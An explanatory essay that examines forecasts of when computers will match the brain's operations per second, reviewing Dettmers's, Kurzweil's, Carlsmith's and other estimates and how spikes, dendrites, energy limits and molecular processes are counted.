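# Claims that computers will not match the brain's computational power this century: the arguments and their assumptions

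## The claim, and four things that "matching the brain" can mean

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long compared computers with the human brain by the number of elementary operations each carries out per second. Some expected computers to match the brain around 2020. Others think no computer will do so before 2100, and a few think none ever will.

The most detailed case for a late date is a 2015 essay, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, by Tim Dettmers, a researcher who works on making large AI models run efficiently. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second. The fastest computer of the time performed about 0.58 × 10^15 on a demanding test program. To close that gap, computers must double in speed about 21 times, and if each doubling takes three years, they would match the brain in 2078. Dettmers thought even that date might be too early, because his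 figure for the brain left out many processes inside the cell and AI programs use a supercomputer less efficiently than the test program does. He wrote that an estimate beyond 2100 "might be not too far off".

### How three numbers fix a date

Call the requirement R: the operations per second that a computer needs in order to match one brain. Call the supply S: the operations per second that the best available computer delivers today. T is the number of years that S takes to double. Then

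years until the match = T × log2(R / S)

where log2(R / S) is simply the number of doublings that lead from S to R.

In an invented example, the brain needs R = 10^18 operations per second, the best computer delivers 10^15, and computer speed doubles every two years. Closing this thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years. If the brain turns out to need a thousand times more, so that R is 10^21, that adds only ten more doublings, and the wait grows from 20 years to 40. If growth also slows to one doubling every three years, the wait becomes 60 years. If the computer also delivers only about a thirtieth of its advertised speed on a stricter test, five more doublings are needed, and the wait becomes 75 years.

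R and S enter the formula only through a logarithm, so a tenfold error in either changes the number of doublings needed by 3.3, while T multiplies the number of doublings. Disagreement over whether the brain needs 10^18 or 10^21 operations can therefore matter less than whether chips double in speed every two years or every four. Dettmers's 21 doublings, counted from 2015, would end after 2100 only if they took more than four years each on average.

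The formula also assumes that the doubling continues for as long as needed. If a physical limit keeps S below R, S will never reach R, whatever the value of T. Several people in the table below argue this way, including Dettmers in his later writing.

R and the step from R to a date are separate claims, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the other. In *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, Steven Byrnes (2021) disputed the figure of 10^21 at length but declined to comment on the growth of computers.

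### The brain and the computer in numbers

Neurons are the nerve cells that carry the brain's signals. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down a long fibre that branches into many endings. At each ending, the spike releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap to another neuron. This junction is called a synapse. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. The chemicals open channels that let charged particles flow into the receiving neuron and towards its cell body. If enough charge builds up there, that neuron usually fires too. Dendrites may also process signals before they reach the cell body, and disagreement about how much processing they do is one of the main reasons estimates of R differ.

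An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on the usual estimates, between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Dettmers gives a total of only 10 trillion synapses (10^13), which looks like a mistake. By his own figures, the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, has a quarter of all neurons, with 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each, which alone comes to 1 to 3 × 10^14. The brain runs on about 20 watts.

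Engineers usually state a computer's speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The prefixes go up in steps of a thousand:

| FLOP/s | Name |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 teraFLOP/s |
| 10^15 | 1 petaFLOP/s |
| 10^18 | 1 exaFLOP/s |
| 10^21 | 1 zettaFLOP/s |

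A computer's peak rate is the speed its chips could reach in theory if they never had to wait for data. Its sustained rate, the speed it reaches on a real program, can be far lower. Dettmers's figure of 0.58 petaFLOP/s is a sustained rate for the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which then ranked first in the world and drew 24 megawatts.

Neurons do no floating-point arithmetic, so any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s depends on someone's choice of which events in the brain to count and how many computer operations each is worth. Two people can agree on every fact of anatomy above and still arrive at values of R that are many powers of ten apart.

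### The forecast that the sceptics oppose

Most of the sceptics wrote in reply to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. As Dettmers summarises him, Kurzweil expected hardware to match the brain's computational power by about 2020 and the first machines with human-level intelligence to appear around 2030. He allowed ten years between the two because programmers could develop the software only once they had fast machines to test it on.

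The date for hardware rested on an estimate that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. Mic's *Scientists Think They Know the Exact Year* gives the same figure, 10,000 trillion calculations per second, in a prediction by the engineer Peter Diamandis that a computer of this speed would come to cost $1,000. Kurzweil was also optimistic about T. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he said that the price-performance of computing took three years to double at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it, and less than one year at the time he spoke.

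Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, whereas Dettmers used the speed of the world's fastest machine for S. Kurzweil's values can still be put into Dettmers's calculation, where going from 0.58 × 10^15 to 10^16 takes just over four doublings. At one year per doubling, the match would come in 2019, almost exactly Kurzweil's date. Even at Dettmers's slow pace of three years per doubling, it would come around 2027. Nearly all of the gap between 2027 and 2078 comes from R, which Dettmers set about 100,000 times higher than Kurzweil did. Spread over 86 billion neurons, Kurzweil's figure is about 116,000 operations per second for each neuron, and Dettmers's is more than 12 billion.

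### Four targets

So far, "matching the brain" has meant that a computer's speed reaches R. People on both sides of the dispute shift from this meaning to others, and at least four need to be distinguished.

*Equal arithmetic speed* is the simplest meaning. A computer meets this standard if it performs R operations per second, whatever it computes, even a weather forecast. Applying the standard requires understanding the brain only well enough to estimate R.

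*Brain emulation* is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. Speed is necessary but far from sufficient, since the programmers must also know what to simulate and get the details from a real brain. Dettmers described problems with the brain simulations of 2015 that a faster computer would not have fixed. They could produce electrical activity that resembled recordings from real tissue, he wrote, but the activity meant nothing and the simulations had no memories.

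A *functional match* is a machine that does the tasks a brain does, by whatever method. Most people mean this by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a person. Such a machine might need fewer operations than the brain if engineers find better methods than evolution did, or more if they find only worse ones. The choice of tasks also matters a good deal, as Dettmers's changes of definition show.

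The last target is to achieve any of these *at the brain's own power*, about 20 watts, which is much harder than doing so with unlimited electricity. Tianhe-2 drew more than a million times as much power as a brain, and on Dettmers's estimate it was also nearly two million times too slow. It therefore fell short of the brain in operations per unit of energy by a factor of about 2 × 10^12. Closing that gap takes 41 doublings, compared with 21 for speed alone.

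The physicist Lawrence Krauss reached nearly the same number in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's entire power consumption. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, so the gap is a factor of 10^12, or 40 doublings. Because computing per watt had been doubling about every three years, he expected closing the gap to take about 120 years. This is the same three-term formula, with energy efficiency in place of speed. It doesn't rule out a machine that matches the brain but uses far more power.

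A claim can be true of one target and false of another. One reader of Byrnes's post remarked that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if one replaces "AGI" with "whole brain emulation". That seems right, because a count of what happens in neurons and dendrites is roughly a count of what an emulation would have to compute. Matching the brain's function would require the same amount of computation only if no other method needs less. Dettmers holds that premise, and in 2015 he called the contrary view "rather arrogant", but the premise needs its own argument.

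### Who claims what, and by when

Dettmers has stated his position at least three times, each time making a claim about something different. In 2015 he estimated arithmetic speed and treated human-like AI as dependent on it. Around 2020, in comments on the forum LessWrong under the name tim_dettmers, he wrote that AGI would be physically impossible on classical (non-quantum) computers. He thought capability could increase perhaps another hundredfold. He put some probability on AGI from quantum computers in about 2035 to 2037 and the rest on after 2100, which a friend had suggested in place of his own "never".

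His prediction depended on his definition of AGI as well as on the physics. By AGI he meant here a system that answers like a competent human and makes no "silly" mistakes. He wrote that his estimate was very different from what others suggested, and he attributed the difference to his background and to this definition. If such mistakes were allowed, and the machine only had to solve problems better than people do on average, he would be "pretty much in line" with the predictions of someone he names only as Ethan, with whom he had discussed the question.

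In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers no longer made an exception for quantum computers and said that AGI will never happen. He required "true AGI" to do physical work as well, which he described as the largest sector of the economy. He no longer estimated the number of operations the brain performs. He argued instead that chips have stopped improving and that progress requires ever more resources, so his argument doesn't depend on the 10^21 figure from ten years earlier.

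The other claimants' positions differ from his and from one another's. In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote against Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which machines more intelligent than people would set off runaway technical change. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument, which was about software rather than FLOP/s: human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software would not be ready in time. They did not claim that it would never be ready. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they granted that the brain is finite and that the complexity researchers keep finding in it will one day stop growing.

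Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, said in a 2013 statement reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." In an interview with Singularity Weblog, he and Ronald Cicurel extended this claim to every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. If they are right, R has no value, because no number of operations per second would be enough for an emulation. Whether a computer could match the brain's functions by some other method is a separate question, though Nicolelis also dismissed the singularity as "a bunch of hot air".

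Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that a superintelligence would have to surpass a large population of brains working together, not just one, and would probably consume far more energy than an industrialised country has available. They called superintelligence "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future", but only with current computer architectures, and suggested that new technologies, including ones that imitate biology, might overcome the energy problem.

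| Claimant | Target said to be out of reach | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Functional match, for lack of software | Not by 2045 |
| Nicolelis, 2013 | Brain emulation | Never |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Equal arithmetic speed, and human-like AI with it | 2037 at the earliest, more likely after 2080, perhaps after 2100 |
| Krauss, 2015 | Equal capability at the brain's own power | About 120 years, so around 2135 |
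| Dettmers, about 2020 | Functional match without "silly" mistakes, on classical computers | Never (entered as "after 2100") |
| Stiefel and Coggan, 2023 | Superintelligence, on current architectures | Not in the "foreseeable future" |
| Dettmers, 2025 | Functional match that includes physical work | Never |

Only Dettmers in 2015 and Krauss counted doublings to reach a date, and of the two, only Dettmers gave a figure for the brain in operations per second. His essay is therefore the one that later measurements of brains and computers can contradict most directly.

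## How the brain's operations per second are counted

Most estimates of R, the operations per second that a computer needs to match one brain, start from the spikes that arrive at synapses. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, worked through this count in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

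### Counting spikes

The number of synapses is the least disputed of the three, at 10^14 to 10^15.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but most fire far less often because each spike uses energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for only 0.16 spikes per second on average. When he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses, the figure rose only to 0.94. He calculated that at 1.8 spikes per second, these neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the silent ones. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy argument and used 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

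The remaining quantity to estimate is the number of FLOP per spike. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can represent this with one addition, so the low value is 1 FLOP. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar thought one addition too crude, because the current through a synapse rises and falls over about 20 milliseconds and the timing may matter. He allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith took 100 as his high value, to leave room for details nobody has thought of.

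| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 |

So the high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, even though both count the same kind of event.

Older estimates used the same approach but assumed that neurons fire faster. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes per second and got 10^16. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second, counted each as five bits of information, and got about 10^17. The estimates of this kind that Carlsmith collected run from 10^12 to 10^17, and they differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. They all assume that a spike at a synapse is the right thing to count, and all are wrong if it isn't, so they should not be treated as a dozen independent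 measurements that roughly agree.

The count also rests on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several FLOP. A synapse that receives one spike per second receives none in 999 of its 1,000 steps, so most of these updates look avoidable. Carlsmith calls the extra computation an engineering problem rather than a feature of the brain, which seems right, at least for synapses whose strength isn't changing.

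A simulation must also calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each simulated millisecond. The older Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200. For 10^11 neurons, the two models require roughly 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total stays close to the range in the table.

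Learning, which strengthens or weakens synapses, also requires computation. In the simplest rules neuroscientists use, the change depends on whether the neurons on either side of the synapse have fired, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. With the learning method behind most modern AI, a network needs roughly two to three times as much computation as one that doesn't learn. Carlsmith therefore allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which again leaves the total in about the same range. But nobody knows what rule the brain uses, and he regarded learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the count. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain might adjust its ion channels, the tiny gates through which charged particles enter a neuron, as well as its synapses. That would raise the count, because a neuron has many more ion channels than synapses.

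### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power without counting synapses. He took a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, measured how much computation the job took, and scaled that figure up to the whole brain. He chose the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that detects light and does the first processing of an image.

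Moravec (1998) reasoned that the retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and that it refreshes them about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

Matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions per second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

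This method is attractive because it needs no theory of what happens inside neurons, but its weakness is the scaling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13, ten times less. Neither choice is well justified. The retina passes signals almost entirely in one direction, from the light detectors towards the brain, while the cortex is full of loops and has to learn many different tasks. A cubic millimetre of cortex may therefore do much more computation than a cubic millimetre of retina, or less.

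It also isn't certain that the robot programs matched the retina. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, to predict the spikes that retinal cells send in response to natural images. According to Carlsmith, such networks can take 10^7 FLOP/s or more per cell. At that rate a million cells would take 10^13 FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, and his scaling would then give 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treated these results as weak evidence. One reason for caution is that a network trained to predict every spike of a cell may do far more computation than a program that only has to find edges.

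### How much detail an emulation needs

Moravec wanted to know what it takes to do the brain's job. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked a more demanding question: what it takes to emulate a particular brain. They listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics, and for most of them they estimated the computation. These are six of them:

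| Level | What the simulation tracks | Items | FLOP per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual spikes | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
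| 7 | Proteins and gene activity as well | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

A compartment is a short piece of a neuron that the program treats as having a single voltage.

The total rises with finer detail because there are more items to simulate and because smaller things move faster, so the program must take more steps for each second of brain time. The number of steps matters most at the bottom of the table, where simulating single molecules takes 10^15 steps per second, compared with a thousand for spikes.

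The figures are rough. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable", and their arithmetic has at least two errors. Carlsmith noticed that the three inputs at level 4 multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The appendix also gives a second estimate for a level-5 simulation, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments each and 1,200 FLOP per compartment to get 1.2 × 10^18. But the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP to simulate one millisecond. A full second takes a thousand times more, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10^21, much closer to the 10^22 in the table.

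The right level at which to emulate the brain depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who knows the ones and zeros in a computer chip can predict what the chip will do next without following individual electrons. No such shortcut exists for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep disturbing large ones. If the brain is like the chip at some level, an emulation can ignore everything below that level; otherwise, emulation is not feasible.

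Nobody has determined by experiment which level of detail is needed to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled a workshop in Oxford in 2007, and the consensus was for levels 4 to 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two people thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that at least the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The participants were mostly interested in building emulations, so the poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general think.

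A figure from the computer industry falls below this whole range. In March 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who led a project to reverse-engineer the brain's abilities, said that a computer comparable to the brain would need more than 3.8 × 10^16 operations per second and about 3,584 terabytes of memory. Scientific American's *Computers have a lot to learn from the human brain, engineers say* reported these figures without a method, and Carlsmith couldn't find one either. Both are a little over 400 times the capacity the article gives for IBM's BlueGene machine (92 trillion operations per second and 8 terabytes), so Modha may have scaled up from a smaller simulation on BlueGene, though this is a guess. A paper he co-wrote in 2009 put a real-time simulation of the human brain at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, about 26 times higher. He also predicted that computers would simulate the workings of the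 human brain by 2018, which did not happen.

### Carlsmith's four methods and his odds

Carlsmith grouped all such estimates under four methods, including the mechanistic, functional and limit methods. The *mechanistic* method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts, as in the spike count and in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The *functional* method scales up from the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, as Moravec did. The *limit* method calculates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support.

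The *communication* method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts (2015) estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain, then divided this by the ratio of such crossings to FLOP/s in a few real computers. The result is between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The method assumes that brains balance communication and arithmetic as those computers do, but there is no particular reason why they should. Carlsmith did not vet the estimate and gave it little attention.

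He also cautioned that a model of the brain can show that some number of FLOP/s is enough to match it, but not that a machine needs that many. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge and studies an old steel one nearby. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, the builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need only half as many.

His conclusions take the form of personal odds:

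- It is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does.
- There is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

Both assume that someone has already written or trained the right software, and Carlsmith thought doing so might be very hard. Of the four methods, he trusted the mechanistic one most, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

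Carlsmith's odds are best read as the considered opinion of someone who studied the evidence closely but is not a neuroscientist. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He also noticed that some experts start with a simple model and ask for proof that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Neither kind of proof exists yet, so an expert's estimate depends largely on the starting point. The second of Carlsmith's odds, a chance of about 10% that the brain's equivalent is more than about 10^21 operations per second, is the one that bears on late dates. Dettmers's estimate of at least 10^21 falls in that range.

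### What 20 watts can pay for

The limit method starts from a result in physics. The laws of physics don't let information simply vanish. When a computer erases a bit, for instance by resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, which is to say as heat. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* gives this explanation of the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must cost:

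E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so one erasure costs at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, and

20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

The brain cannot erase bits faster than this rate without more power. Carlsmith cites a bound about twice as high, 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, from a 2016 paper by Anders Sandberg. Sandberg gave the energy needed to erase a bit as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is what the formula gives with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. This looks like a mistake, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

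A computer performing 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s may not be fast enough to simulate a brain. The limit applies to the brain's own erasures, and a program that imitates a physical process may need far more operations than the process has erasures. For example, water molecules in a glass collide without computing anything, but a program that tracks them must calculate every collision. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, some 60 million times the bound above. His estimate doesn't conflict with the bound, because the computer would need far more power than a brain uses.

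The limit is more relevant to a machine that only has to do the brain's tasks, but the argument then needs the extra premise that whenever the brain takes a useful step that erases a bit, a computer can take an equivalent step with about one FLOP. This is plausible, because one FLOP handles at least several bits at once, but no law of physics guarantees it. The method also doesn't count steps that erase nothing, because in principle they can use almost no energy. Carlsmith thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit, and some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident of this, but he didn't consider the method conclusive.

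The brain is probably nowhere near the thermodynamic limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If that ratio held for all of the brain's 20 watts, the brain would process roughly 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second. This crude calculation gives nearly the same range as the spike count, and because it is based on energy use, it doesn't depend on choosing which events to count.

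### Does the inside of a neuron raise the count?

The spike count assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum is large enough. If the neuron does more than this, one FLOP per spike is too low an estimate, and even 100 may be too low. Carlsmith thought processing in dendrites was probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires.

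Dendrites do more than add up their inputs. They have their own ion channels and can produce local spikes that never reach the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so at least some of these probably do something useful.

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in *Science* on dendrites in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found a kind of local spike that was largest when the input only just passed a threshold and shrank as the input grew. Ordinary spikes are all or nothing, so their size doesn't depend on how far the input exceeds the threshold. In a computer model, a dendrite with the new kind of spike could respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. Computer scientists call this function "exclusive or", and a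 device that only adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can't perform it.

A dendrite can compute "exclusive or", which the textbook model of a neuron can't. This adds very little to R, because an artificial network can compute the same function with two or three units and about ten FLOP.

An experiment by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London could add a lot to the count. They circulated it as a preprint and published it in *Neuron* in 2021. They fed random patterns of input spikes to an existing, very detailed simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, recorded the output, and trained artificial networks to predict that output to the millisecond. Small networks failed. According to the published paper, the task needs a network with five to eight layers of artificial units. The network that Carlsmith analysed had seven layers with 128 channels each, and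 it explained about 95% of the variation in the voltage of the cell body.

Beniaguev and his colleagues also found why the simulated neuron was difficult to imitate. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, channels whose opening depends on the existing voltage as well as on the incoming chemical. When the researchers removed this voltage dependence from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

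Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs at 35 points in time for each of its 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take 3.4 million more. Rounding the total up to 10 million per simulated millisecond, and counting 2 FLOP for each multiplication and its addition, gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the upper end of the estimate based on counting spikes.

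This is the best experimental support for a very high requirement, but it measures the computation needed for one particular way to predict a neuron's behaviour, and there are others. The detailed simulation that the network imitates would take far more computation, 10^24 FLOP/s for all the brain's neurons on Carlsmith's very loose estimate. The network reproduces nearly the same behaviour with about a thousandth of that, and Beniaguev and his colleagues said that a much smaller network might exist.

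In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues described a smaller model with a structure inspired by real neurons, including internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had millions. If a program uses each of these numbers about once per millisecond, at 2 FLOP a time, the whole brain comes to roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Whole-brain estimates based on this same simulated neuron have therefore fallen from 10^24 to 10^21 and then to about 10^18 FLOP/s as people found better ways to imitate it, and they could fall further.

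The estimate may be too low, because the simulated neuron is simpler than a real one and is modeled on a rat's. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues applied the same approach to models of human and rat neurons in a 2024 preprint and found the human ones clearly harder to imitate, mainly because of their larger dendrites and NMDA receptors. But the estimate may also be too high, because multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Only about a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the rest are tiny cells with a handful of inputs each. If only the cortical neurons require 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s each, the total drops to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

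There is also a general argument, suggested to Carlsmith by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that dendrites can't add very much to the count. Dendrites form a tree, and a tree can't have more branching points than tips. A simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and one threshold step, which might take 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among 10 branches, each with its own threshold step before the results meet at the cell body, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Even with one threshold step for every input, the total rises by a factor of only about 11.

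Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument: it compares operations per time step, but the low estimate counts operations per spike. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once per second receives about one spike per millisecond, for which the estimate counts 1 FLOP. If a program must recompute 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, it needs at least 100 FLOP each time. Dendrites could therefore raise the low estimate a hundredfold or more, unless the program can skip inactive branches. That increase is still much smaller than the factor of ten million or more between the lower spike-based estimates and 10^21.

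The disagreement is over what a successful imitation proves. To predict exactly when a neuron will fire, a model has to capture everything that affects the timing, whether or not the brain uses it. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that does not mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by training a single living neuron to do something that takes a network of several layers, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons use their complexity. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that it would work.

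The evidence so far favours a modest increase in the estimate. Simple models predict many kinds of neuron fairly well. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to capture 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed simulated neuron, while a one-layer network captured 82%. Many of the successful predictions are for neurons in the retina or cells in a dish, where prediction is easiest, so neurons deeper in the brain may be harder to predict. But no experiment has yet shown a neuron doing a task that needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

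### Slow signals, glia and microtubules

Neurons also communicate in ways that the spike count leaves out. They release peptides, small chains of amino acids that drift through the fluid between cells and change how whole groups of neurons behave. The brain also has about as many glial cells as neurons. Glia take part in some computations, though biologists long thought they only fed and supported the neurons. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues found that in zebrafish, one type of glial cell, the astrocyte, tracks how often the fish's efforts to swim have failed and eventually makes it give up.

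Signals such as those from neuropeptides and astrocytes affect what an animal does, but simulating them need not take many operations per second, because most of them are slow. A program has to update a quantity only about as often as it changes. A nerve terminal may need several hundred spikes before it releases one packet of peptide, and the effects can last from a fraction of a second to many minutes. Astrocytes can react within about 120 milliseconds, but many of their responses take seconds.

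Updating slow chemicals less often greatly reduces the computation a simulation needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each neuron responds to 100 different slow chemicals, and a program updates each of them ten times per second at 10 FLOP per update. That takes 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 also follows about 100 chemicals, but it tracks them separately in 10^16 compartments and updates them 10,000 times per second, which takes 10^25 FLOP/s. With ten updates per second, the same level would take 10^22 FLOP/s.

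The argument from speed is a rule of thumb that can fail, because many slow processes can add up to a lot of computation. The biologist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that the chemistry inside a neuron performs about a million computations per second. That would come to 10^17 per second for the whole brain, which equals the highest estimate from counting spikes. Some chemistry also depends on fast events. For example, certain synapses change strength according to which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of a few milliseconds. Eve Marder, who studies small nerve circuits in crabs and lobsters, warned Carlsmith that the neat division into fast and slow processes comes partly from the limits of experiments, and that the two interact in real tissue.

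Some estimates count operations at a much smaller scale, inside the cell. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport. The physicist Jack Tuszynski proposed in 2006 that the units of these tubes might switch between states and so store and process information. If the brain has nearly 10^20 such units and each can switch a billion times per second, the brain could perform between 10^28 and 10^29 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom list the estimate as 10^28 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith lists the same paper at 10^21. These two summaries of one source differ by a factor of ten million, which suggests that the estimate is poorly constrained.

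Under the Landauer limit, the larger figure of 10^28 switches per second would require at least 30 million watts if each switch erased a bit, but the brain uses only 20. Either the switches erase almost nothing, which would be very unusual for a computer, or there are far fewer of them.

The philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar argument in 2002 for counting proteins as processors. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard assumes a billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons and gives the total as 10^17, though the product is 10^20. Carlsmith lists the resulting estimate as 10^21, while Sandberg and Bostrom list it as 10^23. AI Impacts, which reprinted Sandberg and Bostrom's list, said that some of the entries did not look credible even on the surface, but did not say which.

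The deeper problem with these estimates is that they count all molecular activity, whether or not it affects what the brain does. Carlsmith's rule was that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Proteins affect those signals, since they make up the ion channels and receptors, but a model of the signals already includes their effect without counting each molecule separately. Adding 10^28 operations for microtubules would require showing that their switching affects when neurons fire, in a way that no simpler description could capture.

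Dendrites are the only detail below the level of the spike for which experiments have quantified the computation required. The table sorts the main estimates by how finely they divide the brain.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP/s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The retina's job, scaled up by size | 10^14 (instructions) | Moravec |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | Sandberg and Bostrom, level 3 |
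| Spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Carlsmith |
| Not stated | 3.8 × 10^16 | Modha |
| Signals crossing connections, compared with computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | AI Impacts |
| Spikes, with every connection updated each millisecond | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 |
| One compact model for each neuron | about 2 × 10^18 | Scaled up from Spieler and colleagues |
| One seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | Scaled up by Carlsmith from Beniaguev and colleagues |
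| Voltages in every part of every neuron | 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 |
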